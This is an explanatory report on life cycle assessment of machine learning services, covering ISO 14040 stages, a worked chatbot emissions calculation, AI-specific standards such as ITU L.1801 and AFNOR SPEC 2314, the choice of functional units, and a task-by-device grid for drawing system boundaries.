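# Life cycle assessment of machine learning systems: phases, functional units and system boundaries

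## Life cycle assessment and machine learning in outline

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a method for adding up the environmental impacts of a product or service over its whole life, from the extraction of raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) govern it. ISO's *Environmental management — Life cycle assessment* (2006), known as ISO 14040, sets out the principles and framework, and ISO 14044 gives the detailed requirements. ISO last reviewed the framework in 2022 and confirmed it without changes. ISO 14040 counts services and software as products, so LCA can be applied to a chatbot as well as a car. Its full text appears in BBSQ's *Environmental management* (2023), a draft national standard circulated by the Bahamas Bureau of Standards and Quality. In this report, the product being assessed is an AI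 service, which means what a machine learning model delivers to its users, together with the software work and equipment needed to deliver it.

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters until the model's output fits example data. Inference means running the finished model on new input, as a chatbot does each time it answers someone. Training and inference both consist largely of matrix arithmetic, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do quickly by carrying out many operations in parallel. GPUs are housed in servers, alongside ordinary processors, memory and storage. The servers are usually kept in data centres, which are buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network connections. A GPU-hour, the common measure of computing work, is one GPU occupied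 for one hour.

Machine learning software has four phases, in order: data work (collecting, cleaning and storing), research and development, training, and inference. Clemm and Wimalawarne (2024) observe in *Towards Green AI* that code functions only with hardware, so an environmental assessment of a model is largely an assessment of the machines it runs on.

### The four stages

An invented chatbot will do as an example. Producing 1,000 answers takes 0.2 GPU-hours. Each GPU-hour draws 0.8 kWh of electricity, cooling included, and carries 8 g of CO₂e from the making of the hardware. Each kilowatt-hour emits 400 g of CO₂e. (CO₂e, carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses a mixture of greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.)

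An LCA begins with **goal and scope**, which sets out who wants to know what, and why. The analyst chooses the functional unit, the measured amount of service, at a stated quality, to which all impacts are scaled. For a car it is typically a kilometre travelled. For the chatbot it might be 1,000 answers of a given length and accuracy. The reference flow is what a particular system needs to deliver that unit. In the hand-drying example that BBSQ reprints from ISO, paper towels and a hot-air dryer share a functional unit, a number of pairs of hands dried, but the reference flow is grams of paper for the towels and a volume of hot air for the dryer. The chatbot's reference flow starts with 0.2 GPU-hours, and a rival with a larger model might need 0.5 for the same answers. The scope also includes the system boundary, which defines which processes are counted, and a cut-off rule, the stated criterion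 for omitting small or unknown flows.

The **life cycle inventory** comes next and lists all the resources that the processes inside the boundary take in and all the substances they give off. Its building block is the unit process, the smallest activity for which the analyst has input and output data, such as generating electricity or running a server. *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues, 2021), whose adaptation of LCA to machine learning is the basis for much later work, distinguishes economic flows from environmental flows. An economic flow links two unit processes inside the human economy, as when electricity passes from a power station to a data centre. An environmental flow, which ISO calls an elementary flow, crosses between the economy and nature, as when crude oil is extracted or carbon dioxide is released into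 the air. Ideally the analyst follows each economic flow back until only environmental flows cross the boundary.

Equipment rarely serves only one purpose, so most inventories also need allocation, a rule for dividing a shared burden among its uses. The chatbot's 8 g per GPU-hour depends on such a rule. If making the hardware emitted 400 kg of CO₂e and the hardware did 50,000 hours of work before retirement, an even split by time would assign 8 g to each hour.

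**Impact assessment** translates the inventory into effects such as global warming, water scarcity or the depletion of metals. Each effect has an indicator, and characterisation factors convert different substances into that indicator's unit. Methane, for example, is converted into grams of CO₂e. The result is a profile with one figure per kind of impact. ISO 14040 states that there is no scientific basis for combining the profile into a single score, because weighing water against carbon requires a value choice.

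In the last stage, **interpretation**, the analyst checks that the data are complete and consistent, tests how sensitive the result is to the assumptions, and draws conclusions that fit the goal. The analyst often returns to an earlier stage, for instance when a process outside the boundary turns out to matter. LCA estimates potential impact per functional unit and does not predict how much damage will occur in a given place.

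### The arithmetic

An inventory is a system of linear equations. The chatbot's inventory has three unit processes, one per column below. Positive entries are outputs and negative entries are inputs.

| | Answering | Running a GPU | Generating electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (thousands) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPU-hours | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Electricity (kWh) | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Emissions (g CO₂e) | 0 | 8 | 400 |

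The first three rows form the technology matrix, *A*, and hold the economic flows. The bottom row is the environmental matrix, *B*. The vector *f* states the final demand, here one thousand answers and nothing else, so *f* = (1, 0, 0). The unknown is the scaling vector *s*, which gives the amount of each process needed to meet that demand exactly:

*A s* = *f*

Row by row, the answering process runs once, so *s*₁ = 1. The GPU must supply what answering consumes, so *s*₂ = 0.2. The power station must supply what the GPU consumes, so *s*₃ = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Emissions follow from the second equation:

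*g* = *B s* = (0 × 1) + (8 × 0.2) + (400 × 0.16) = 1.6 + 64 = 65.6 g CO₂e

This sum is simple enough to do by hand. The matrices are more useful when processes depend on one another in a loop, which *Between Green Hills and Green Bills* (2024), a study of Swiss energy planning, gives as a reason for using them. Suppose the grid operator forecasts demand on the same GPUs and uses 0.001 GPU-hours per kilowatt-hour. Electricity and computing then each require the other, so multiplying along the chain never ends. Writing −0.001 into the GPU-hours row of the electricity column and solving again gives the answer directly, 65.65 g.

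The general solution is *g* = *B A*⁻¹ *f*, as *Spatio-Temporal Life Cycle Analysis of Electrolytic H2 Production in Australia* (2025) states it for hydrogen plants. This formula works only if *A* is square and invertible, which requires as many processes as products. A data centre that sells both storage and computation breaks this condition because it is one process with two products. Allocation restores the condition by splitting the data centre into two notional processes, each with its share of the inputs and emissions.

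Strictly, *g* should list separate substances, and the characterisation factors should be applied afterwards. The example combines the inventory and the impact assessment because its data are already in CO₂e. A fuller version would give *B* a row for every substance and resource and use the same *s* for all of them.

Even this small case needs interpretation. Electricity accounts for nearly 98% of the total, so an error of a factor of two in the hardware figure hardly matters. Doubling the 8 g raises the result to 67.2 g. If the chatbot ran on a grid that emits 40 g per kilowatt-hour, the total would fall to 8 g and hardware would make up a fifth of it, so the same doubling would add 20%.

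All of this is attributional LCA, which assigns to a service its share of existing impacts. Consequential LCA estimates what changes because of a decision. Morand, Ligozat and Névéol, in *MLCA*, give the example of a bus line, where an attributional study could estimate the impacts of carrying 10,000 people a day over 15 km, and a consequential one the impacts of adding 1,000 passengers a day to the present network. For the chatbot, a consequential study might estimate the impacts of another 1,000 answers. If an idle GPU can produce them, no extra hardware is needed and the 1.6 g for hardware drops out. If a gas plant emitting 500 g per kilowatt-hour covers the extra demand, the electricity contributes 80 g instead of 64 g. If the extra traffic leads the operator to buy more GPUs, the hardware has to be counted again. Ligozat and colleagues use the attributional method for a single service,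 but they think that large deployments require the consequential one, because a large enough rise in demand can open poorer mines or bring more fossil-fuelled power stations into use, and impacts then no longer grow in proportion to demand.

### Two life cycles that meet at the equipment

Unlike a car, an AI service has two life cycles, one for software and one for hardware, and the main contribution of Ligozat and colleagues was to draw both in one diagram. The upper half shows the software tasks, from data acquisition through training to inference. The lower half shows the life cycle of each device those tasks use: production (in which Ligozat and colleagues include raw materials and transport), use, and end of life. The halves join where a task uses a device. Clemm and Wimalawarne later arrived at much the same scheme, with parallel hardware and software life cycles that meet at the use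 stage.

The upper half determines which machines the service needs and for how long. The direct impacts all arise in the lower half, in mines, chip factories, power stations and scrapyards. To assess a training run, the analyst identifies the devices it occupied, counts the electricity they drew, and adds a share of the impacts of making and disposing of them. Electricity and cooling make up the operational impact, and the assigned share of production, transport and end of life makes up the embodied impact. The same procedure applies to data work, research and inference.

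Ligozat and colleagues use the example of a smart building in which a model controls the heating. The thermostats exist only for this service, so it accounts for all the impacts of their production, use and end of life, which an assessment of the training server alone would omit. The servers that train and run the model also do other work, so the service accounts for only a share of the impacts of their production and disposal, divided for instance by execution time. It also accounts for the additional electricity its own program uses and a share of the electricity the servers use just by being switched on.

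To a software engineer, the "use" of a model means inference. In LCA, however, the use phase is the stage in which equipment is running, so a server is in its use phase whether it is training a model or answering questions. Ligozat and colleagues apply the term only to hardware, and the rest of this report follows that convention.

Their picture covers only first-order effects, which come from the equipment itself. Second-order effects come from how the service changes the activity it is used for, such as heating a building with less gas. Third-order effects are wider changes in behaviour and the economy, such as the building's occupants spending the savings on flights.

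### How burdens shift

Four software phases and three hardware phases make twelve combinations, each with several kinds of impact. Most early studies of machine learning measured only the carbon emitted by running the hardware during training, which is one impact of one combination. The omissions matter because a change that lowers one burden can raise another. LCA practitioners call this burden shifting, and ISO 14040 gives exposing it as one reason to assess the whole life cycle.

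In *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) modelled a single server in Germany that trains an image classifier every day from 2021 to the end of 2026. In one scenario, the owner replaces the original GPU with a more efficient one in 2021 and keeps the daily workload constant, at a level that had kept the old card busy 90% of the time. Emissions from running the server fall from 2,878 to 2,126 kg of CO₂e, while emissions from hardware rise from 994 to 1,247 kg. Total carbon therefore drops by 13%. Operational water use drops by 26%, but embodied water use rises by 21% and the depletion of metals and minerals by 10%. Embodied water use was already more than a thousand times operational use, so the water saved in Germany is trivial compared with the extra water stress where companies make the parts.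 On a lightly loaded server, the same purchase saves no carbon. The researchers say their hardware data are accurate to an order of magnitude, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the hardware effects is more certain, because each replacement requires manufacturing another GPU.

Burdens also move between software phases. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "reasoning" models, which use more computing on each answer to reach a performance that would otherwise take more training. Someone who measured only training would record a saving. A single training run can also be a small part of the work of developing a model. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, examined the development logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and found that training the final version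 accounted for only about 4% of the environmental impact of creating it.

The phase that dominates differs from case to case, so an assessor needs at least a rough count of every phase before deciding which are safe to ignore. In a research project, the dominant phase is experimentation. In large commercial systems it can be inference. Fernandez and colleagues cite reports that inference makes up about 70% of the power Meta uses for AI and 60% at Google. Counting inference alone might be enough for a rough carbon figure at that scale, although at Google it would miss two-fifths of the electricity used for AI and all of the hardware production.

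### From a training run to an international recommendation

Measurement began with *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the energy needed to train popular language models and converted it into dollars and carbon emissions. Their most quoted figure, 284 tonnes of CO₂e from about 656,000 kWh, is an estimate for a neural architecture search, an automated trial of many model designs. Later papers, including Clemm and Wimalawarne's, often present it as the emissions from training one model. Patterson and colleagues revisited the estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) and found that a low-carbon location and a leaner design could cut such emissions about a hundredfold. They counted only emissions from operating computers and data centres.

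Software tools for the same purpose appeared in these years, among them Green Algorithms and CodeCarbon. According to Morand and colleagues, all of them rest on one formula:

emissions = carbon intensity × PUE × power × time

Carbon intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour, and power is what the processors and memory draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling and other overheads. For the chatbot, the formula gives the 64 g from electricity. It excludes the 1.6 g from making the hardware, as well as water and metals.

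Ligozat and colleagues set out the wider method in 2021, when hardly anyone had applied LCA to AI services and there was almost no data on GPU manufacture. Morand and colleagues then built MLCA, a tool that estimates the production impacts of graphics cards and reports metal depletion and primary energy as well as carbon. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review, mapped 43 contributions onto the life cycle and found that they mostly covered training and inference, and rarely logistics or recycling.

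Standards bodies were the last to publish guidance. In 2024, France's AFNOR published a reference document that divides the life of an AI system into seven phases, from data to end of life. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) follows it. On 6 February 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, approved Recommendation L.1801, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026). In *Measuring the environmental footprint of ICTs*, ITU adviser Úbeda (2026) calls it the world's first full methodology standard for AI systems.

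The technically equivalent European text, ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), combines the two life cycles. It places initial training in the production stage, together with hardware manufacture, and inference in the use stage. A "production" figure that follows this scheme therefore includes the electricity used for initial training, which Ligozat and colleagues would count under the use of equipment. ETSI requires assessors to report training separately as well, so a reader can subtract it before comparing production figures from the two schemes.

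## Stating the question and defining the functional unit

ISO 14040 has the assessor record who wants to know what, and why, along with who will read the results and whether anyone will use them to claim publicly that one product is better than another. These details matter a great deal for an AI service, because a developer, a buyer, a user and a regulator may all ask about the same model and need different numbers.

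### Who is asking

A developer deciding whether to train a new family of models wants to know the environmental impact of creating it. Fernandez and colleagues suggest using a "set of trained foundation models for a language task" as the functional unit in this case. (A foundation model is a broadly trained model that others can adapt to many uses.) For people who only use models, they suggest a processed batch of queries. The developer's unit excludes inference because it covers the models only up to the end of training. The user's unit includes all the inference for the batch, plus a share of the training that shrinks as the model processes more queries.

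A buyer is usually choosing between bids for a contract, so the natural functional unit is the service over the contract period, at the volume the buyer expects. The *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale* (AFNOR SPEC 2314, 2024), a French reference document, is written partly for buyers, including public ones, who want environmental criteria in their purchasing.

Regulators mostly want totals they can check. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. According to the Green Software Foundation, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies, the Act does not require them to measure carbon emissions, does not cover hardware manufacture and sets no standard method. The foundation promotes its own specification as the solution, so it has an interest in making the gap look wide. Still, an energy total without a functional unit cannot show whether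 a model uses too much energy per task or simply performs many tasks.

### Rules an assessor can follow

Recommendation L.1801 has the firmest status of the published rules, and ITU lists it as in force. ITU Recommendations are binding only if a law or contract makes them so. Otherwise, the requirements that ITU presents as mandatory apply only to assessors who want to claim compliance. Those assessors must declare full or partial compliance and justify any exceptions. L.1801 covers single AI systems and comparisons between them, but not national or worldwide totals. The supporting members that ITU names are mostly telecoms companies, such as China Telecom, Nokia and Orange, but also include State Grid of China, Colombia and the French regulator ARCEP. None of the leading American model developers is on the list.

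ETSI put a final draft of ES 204 135, the European twin of L.1801, to a vote of its members from 8 April to 8 June 2026 (version 1.1.0). As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the draft passed. An assessor can cite L.1801 in the meantime.

Complying with L.1801 does not make two companies' figures comparable. L.1801 is based on an older standard for information technology. The European version of that standard, ETSI's *Methodology for environmental Life Cycle Assessment (LCA) of Information and Communication Technology* (2025), excludes comparisons between results from different organisations from its scope, because they would require ensuring that the studies' assumptions and context were equivalent. A comparison that follows L.1801 assesses both systems in one study, with the same functional unit and equivalent methods.

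AFNOR's document has a lower rank and a wider scope. The French environment ministry initiated it, and more than a hundred people contributed between January and June 2024. It records the agreement of that working group only, and AFNOR forbids anyone to present it as a French standard. Besides a calculation method, it contains good practices and a definition of a "frugal" service, which requires the provider to show that a less resource-hungry solution would not have met the same objective. The working group also holds that an assessment can only be relative, comparing two systems. The English summary, *General framework for frugal AI*, by the ministry's innovation laboratory, Ecolab, lists the information providers should attach to the figures they publish, including the scope, the sources of the method, the database, the location of the computing and whether an outsider reviewed the study.

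ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), known as TR 20226, is a technical report and contains no requirements to comply with. It gives an overview of aspects such as workload, waste and location, with some potential metrics for each. CEN-CENELEC's *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a European document of the same type. The European standards bodies are preparing a text with requirements, prEN 18287. DIN's *Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation of artificial intelligence systems*, the German project page for it, describes planned requirements on reporting as well as measurement. StandICT.eu's *Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation of artificial intelligence systems* describes a harmonised method of calculation. DIN planned a draft for October 2026.

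The Software Carbon Intensity specification for AI (SCI for AI) is narrower than all of these because it covers carbon but not water or metals. It extends ISO/IEC 21031:2024, a software standard that expresses emissions as a rate of carbon per functional unit. According to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*, a provider discloses both a provider score, which covers development, training and deployment, and a consumer score, which covers inference and monitoring. Each party sees the emissions it can influence, but a customer who reads only the consumer score misses those from training. Carbon offsets do not improve either score. The timeline in the Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* put ratification at the end of 2025 and submission to ISO in the second quarter of 2026.

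L.1801 is the obvious choice for a public claim about several kinds of impact. An engineering team that wants to track its carbon emissions each month will probably find SCI for AI less work.

### What a functional unit must state

ITU and ETSI require a functional unit to name a function and a quantity that measures how much of it the system delivers. To specify the unit, they adopt four questions from a 2010 European LCA handbook: what the system provides, how much, for how long, and how well. AFNOR asks the same four questions and adds that the assessor should separate the main function from secondary ones.

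Suppose a city wants a chatbot for its help desk. A usable functional unit would be "answer 200,000 residents' questions about city services over one year, with at least 85% of answers correct in the judgment of staff, and the first words on screen within two seconds". It doesn't mention models, GPUs or electricity, so a call centre could in principle deliver it too. If several companies bid for the work, only the reference flow, which is what each needs to deliver that unit, would differ between them. One might need 40 GPU-hours and another 100, plus a share of web servers and network equipment.

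The amount of use matters more than the duration. ITU and ETSI note that a valid comparison depends on the intensity of use and the total quantity that results from it. A year of a chatbot that hardly anyone uses is a poor comparison for a year of a busy one.

The wording of the functional unit can also determine whether the assessment includes the AI. ITU and ETSI give the example of a smart fridge with a basic mode that works like any fridge and an enhanced mode in which a model adjusts the cooling to the contents. The function is 200 litres of storage at 5°C for ten years. If the unit specifies the basic mode, the assessor should leave the AI out. If it specifies the enhanced mode, the assessor must include the AI. If it mentions neither, the assessor should include the AI according to the typical mix of basic and enhanced use.

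An annex to the joint text tests five sample units against the criteria. The table gives the verdicts on the four questions.

| Sample unit | What | How much | How long | How well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: *X* prompt tokens and *Y* generated tokens | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Images: *X* bytes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Speech recognition: *X* bytes of audio | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
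| Video: *X* bytes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Network management: traffic prediction for switching equipment off and on | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

(A token is the piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes in one step.)

"Not applicable" is a generous description. ITU and ETSI concede in a note that none of the samples meets the duration criterion, and argue that duration hardly matters for making an image. They largely leave the quality of text undefined, asking whether it would mean easy reading, correct grammar, interest or the absence of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Elsewhere they advise assessors to add a quality level taken from the system's own requirements. An assessor who copies the sample unit for text without that addition omits quality, the hardest part to specify.

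The passes for quality are harder to accept. ITU and ETSI reason that a number of bytes already reflects the quality of the picture or recording. But file size depends heavily on compression, and a sharp picture can take up just as many bytes if it shows the wrong thing. In speech recognition, the bytes measure the size of the input recording, not the errors in the transcript. An hour of speech occupies about 115 MB uncompressed (16,000 samples a second, 16 bits each) and about 14 MB at a common compressed rate of 32 kilobits a second. The same transcription would therefore appear to have about an eighth of the impact per byte if the customer sent the larger file. A functional unit of "one hour of speech, transcribed with at most 5% of words wrong" would limit errors and would not depend on compression.

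ITU and ETSI give two further examples in their reporting rules, "per inference operation" and "per training cycle". Both describe an activity of the machine and would be poor answers to the "how well" question. ITU and ETSI also allow per-prompt figures, such as emissions per prompt, to serve as a functional unit if they include the impacts of the full life cycle, but most published ones cover much less.

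Updates and bug fixes do not change the functional unit. However, if the developer changes the requirements the system was built to meet, ITU and ETSI treat the result as a new AI system, which may need its own functional unit.

### The units people use

Published studies and specifications use a wide range of units. The unit in MLCA, a tool by Morand and colleagues, is running program X on hardware Y for Z hours. In their study of the speech model Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues used a released model with a latency of 200 milliseconds. The French developer Mistral AI uses a 400-token answer. SCI for AI sets the unit by type of system: tokens for language models, inferences for classifiers, and floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) for training efficiency.

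| Unit | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Program X on hardware Y for Z hours | The computing | Whether the program achieves anything |
| One GPU-hour | Occupation of one processor | The type of GPU and the work it does |
| A released model with 200 ms latency | The product and its speed | Other aspects of quality, and later use |
| A batch of queries | The number of requests | Their length and difficulty, and the quality of the answers |
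| A token | A small amount of text | Whether anyone needed the text |
| A 400-token answer | The length of the answer | Whether it is correct |
| A completed task | The result | The choice of tasks, and who checks them |

The first two are reference flows used as functional units. In the chatbot example of the previous section, running a GPU for an hour emits 328 g of CO₂e (8 g for hardware and 320 g for electricity). If an engineer rewrites the software so that 1,000 answers take 0.1 GPU-hours instead of 0.2, emissions per 1,000 answers fall by half, from 65.6 to 32.8 g. Emissions per GPU-hour stay at 328 g, so an assessor who used that unit would see no improvement. Floating-point operations have the same defect, and Fernandez and colleagues add that operation counts often correlate poorly with real energy use. Such units are still useful in some cases. A researcher can use MLCA to estimate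 the impact of a program before running it, without defining the program's function. For a company that rents out GPUs, the GPU-hour is the product, so it is a reasonable functional unit.

AFNOR takes a longer view and sets the unit at one year. For an AI system, the unit is to make the system available for a year for *x* requests. For a whole AI service, it is to provide the service for a year to all its users, which brings in web servers, networks and the users' own devices. The year should be one in which demand is steady or grows at a known rate. The result for a system takes the form

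impact = *ax* + *b* + *cy*

where *a* is the impact of one inference, *b* that of training and other fixed items, *c* that of one retraining, and *y* the number of retrainings in the year. Suppose the chatbot answers a billion questions a year, training emitted 20 tonnes, and the operator retrains it three times at 2 tonnes each. The year comes to 65.6 + 20 + 6 = 91.6 tonnes, or 91.6 g per 1,000 answers. If traffic then halves, the total falls to 58.8 tonnes, while the figure per 1,000 answers rises to 117.6 g. A company with a carbon budget would record an improvement, and a user who compares chatbots by the answer would see the opposite.

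Tokens are the most popular unit for language models, mainly because they are easy to count. However, different models split text into tokens differently, so 1,000 tokens from one model may hold more text than 1,000 from another. Comparisons across model families should at least convert tokens to words or characters. The larger objection is that token counts don't measure the quality of the output.

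### A token with conditions attached

Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, tried to make the token a better functional unit by specifying the load, speed and quality at which a model generates it. The load is the number of requests arriving per second. For speed, the first token must appear within one second and later ones must take no more than 200 milliseconds each, roughly the pace of human reading. They measure quality with the Qscore, the output of a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict how well people will like a response. For example, one unit is a token generated at five requests per second, with a Qscore of 10 and within those two speed limits.

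Carbon per functional unit (CFU) is then

CFU = total emissions from all tokens / number of tokens that meet every condition

The total includes both operational and embodied carbon. It also includes the carbon from tokens that fail a condition, but the denominator excludes those tokens, so failures raise a model's carbon per counted token.

Wu and colleagues had open models summarise news articles on one Nvidia H100 GPU, with electricity at 518 g of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour. They tested Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion, at rates from 1 to 20 requests per second. Because they compared sizes within a family, the difference in tokens between families did not affect the comparison.

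At one request per second and a very low quality threshold (a Qscore of −5), the smaller Qwen models emitted less per functional unit. As the threshold rose, emissions per unit rose for every model size, and fastest for the small ones. Above a Qscore of 5, the 7-billion-parameter model emitted the most of the three, and at 15 it emitted more than 1.8 times as much as the 32-billion-parameter model. Llama showed the same pattern, with the larger model emitting over 20% less at high quality thresholds.

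The large model does better because the functional unit counts only tokens that meet the quality bar. Suppose it causes three times the emissions of the small model per raw token. To come out 1.8 times better per functional unit, its share of tokens that pass must be 5.4 times the small model's (3 × 1.8). Most of the small model's output therefore fails at that quality level and counts as waste.

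Higher load, by contrast, favored smaller models. Beyond four requests per second, the 32-billion model could not keep up on this single GPU and its tokens missed the speed limits, so the 14-billion model became the greenest at high quality. When the minimum Qscore was 0, the 7-billion model was the greenest at every load. No size was greenest throughout, so the claim that larger models are greener, or that smaller ones are, holds only for particular quality requirements and loads.

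Measured with the same unit, quantisation, storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, had mixed results. One method, AWQ, stores the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 but converts them back during inference, which takes time. At one request per second and a Qscore of 10, it cut emissions for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by over 20%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to slightly higher output quality, which meant more tokens met the quality threshold. For the 14-billion model, AWQ reduced emissions at low quality thresholds and increased them at high ones, and for the 32-billion model it never reduced them. Another method, W8A8, uses 8 bits for both the parameters and the intermediate results, so it needs no such conversion. It reduced emissions consistently, though by only 5% for the 7-billion model at a Qscore of 10.

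These are single runs on one type of task, without error bars, so differences of a few per cent are weak evidence. Predicted preference is also different from accuracy, since people may like a fluent summary that contains a mistake. Because the functional unit is still a token, a model that uses twice as many tokens to write an equally acceptable summary delivers twice as many functional units. Its CFU may be the same or better, even though the reader got one summary from each model.

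### Two models, three rankings

Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of functional unit can matter. Model A uses 0.5 Wh of electricity per 1,000 tokens, writes 400 tokens per answer and answers 25% of a set of hard questions correctly. Model B uses 0.3 Wh per 1,000 tokens, writes 2,000 tokens per answer and answers 90% of the same questions correctly.

| | Model A | Model B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
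| Per 1,000 tokens | 0.5 Wh | 0.3 Wh | B |
| Per answer | 0.2 Wh | 0.6 Wh | A |
| Per correct answer | 0.80 Wh | 0.67 Wh | B |

The last row divides the electricity per answer by the share of correct answers: 0.2 / 0.25 for A and 0.6 / 0.9 for B. Compared with A, B uses 40% less electricity per token, three times as much per answer, and 17% less per correct answer. Every figure in the table is accurate, and the supplier of either model could advertise using one that favors it.

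"Per correct answer" comes closest to what a user wants, but the comparison depends on how hard the questions are. B spends three times as much electricity on an answer, so it uses less per correct answer only on questions where it is right more than three times as often as A. If A's accuracy rises from 25% to 30%, the two use the same amount. Once A is right more than a third of the time, B uses more even with a perfect score. The functional unit should therefore include the difficulty of the questions, and a figure per correct answer means very little without a named set of questions.

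Dividing energy by accuracy also assumes that wrong answers waste electricity but do no other harm. For A, it means asking four times on average and keeping the one correct answer, which assumes that someone can recognise it and that A does not fail on the same questions every time. If a person spends one minute checking each answer on a 30-watt laptop, which uses 0.5 Wh, A needs (0.2 + 0.5) / 0.25 = 2.8 Wh per correct answer and B needs (0.6 + 0.5) / 0.9 = 1.2 Wh. Including the checking turns B's narrow advantage into a clear one. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medical advice, it is better to set a minimum accuracy. If the minimum is 85%, A does not deliver the functional unit and is excluded from the comparison, however little electricity it uses.

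### Reasoning models, agents and models with many uses

Model B behaves like a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its user may never see most of those tokens. If 1,600 of B's 2,000 tokens are hidden steps, B uses 0.6 Wh for 400 visible tokens, or 1.5 Wh per 1,000. That is three times A's figure, even though B uses less energy per token than A when all tokens are counted.

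ITU and ETSI include these steps in their sample functional unit for text, as "Z thinking tokens" alongside the prompt and generated tokens, though the annex that tests the samples omits them. Including them seems to be a mistake. Model A produces no thinking tokens, so it can never meet a functional unit that specifies 1,600 of them, even when its answer is right. Counting thinking tokens as output would also mean that a model provides more service when it uses more of them on a simple sum. They are an input to the answer, like electricity, and belong in the reference flow.

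Tokens are even less informative as a unit for an agent, a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps, because it may call several models and tools and discard much of what they produce. ITU and ETSI require the assessor to state when several AI systems together provide the function, and warn that this may become very complex with agents. The natural unit is a completed task, such as a software fault repaired so that a given set of tests passes, but the assessor must also count failed attempts. Suppose an agent completes six tasks out of ten, using 50 Wh on each success and 200 Wh on each failure, because it keeps trying until it reaches a limit. The total is 1,100 Wh, or 183 Wh per completed task, compared with 50 Wh if the assessor counts only the successes.

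General-purpose models raise a different problem. The same chatbot translates letters, writes code and answers trivia, and no single unit describes all of these uses. The Green Software Foundation defines separate units for language models, image generators, speech recognition and agents, and expects scores to be comparable only within one type, but everything a language model does still falls under one type. AFNOR's unit, a year of service to all users, avoids choosing a function. This suits a provider tracking its own total, but if two providers' customers do different things, comparing their yearly figures tells them little. Fernandez and colleagues make this criticism of the energy figures from OpenAI and Google, because it is unclear what kind of workload the companies measured.

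An assessor comparing general-purpose models can pick one function and ignore the rest, or define a basket, such as 1,000 requests of different types in fixed proportions. The proportions can change which model ranks first. Suppose the hard question set above consisted of 25% easy questions, on which A is right 70% of the time and B 99%, and 75% difficult ones, on which A is right 10% of the time and B 87%, which gives the overall 25% and 90%. If a buyer's real traffic is half easy and half difficult, A is right 40% of the time and B 93%. Assuming that answers keep the same length, the electricity per correct answer becomes 0.50 Wh for A and 0.65 Wh for B. This reverses the ranking, so the buyer should draw the basket from its own logs before asking suppliers for figures.

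## Drawing the system boundary

After defining the functional unit, the assessor draws the system boundary. Published studies use very different boundaries, so two accurate figures for similar models can differ mainly because one covers more equipment. The safest approach is to list everything first, then exclude items one at a time, giving a reason for each.

### The task-by-device grid

Ligozat and colleagues provide categories that an assessor can use to list what the system includes. The assessor lists every software task, from data work to inference, and the devices each one uses. The devices fall into three tiers: terminals (phones, laptops, thermostats and the developers' own computers), networks, and data centres. Each device has separate entries for production, use and end of life. With four software phases, three tiers and three hardware phases, the grid has at least 36 cells.

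The assessor marks each cell as in, out or unknown. "Unknown" means that the cell belongs inside the boundary but nobody has a figure for it. These cells need their own mark because a blank cell in a spreadsheet counts as zero.

The grid below is for the smart building, where a model controls the heating. The functional unit is one year of heating control for one building. Most of the devices listed come from Ligozat and colleagues. The marks are invented for a hypothetical assessor who has production data for all the equipment but no log of the early trial runs.

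| Software task | Tier | Devices | Production | Use | End of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data work | Terminals | Thermostats | In | In | Unknown |
| | Networks | The building's network equipment | In | In | Unknown |
| | Data centres | Storage and backup servers | In | In | Unknown |
| Research and development | Terminals | Developers' computers | In | In | Unknown |
| | Networks | Equipment at the training site | In | In | Unknown |
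| | Data centres | Servers for trial runs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training | Terminals | IT support staff's computers | Out | Out | Out |
| | Networks | Equipment at the training site | In | In | Unknown |
| | Data centres | Training server and its cooling | In | In | Unknown |
| Inference | Terminals | Thermostats | In | In | Unknown |
| | Terminals | Occupants' phones | Out | Out | Out |
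| | Networks | The building's network equipment | In | In | Unknown |
| | Data centres | Server running the model, and its cooling | In | In | Unknown |

The end-of-life column is mostly unknown because data on discarded electronics are scarce. The trial runs are unknown in every column because there is no record of their hours, which the assessor needs to calculate their electricity use and their share of the servers. A rough range from a similar project would be better than no estimate. The boundary excludes the support staff's computers and the occupants' phones because, in this example, they are used for the service only a few minutes a year.

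The thermostats appear twice because they both collect temperatures and carry out the model's decisions. To avoid double counting, the assessor has to split their production between the two rows or enter it in only one.

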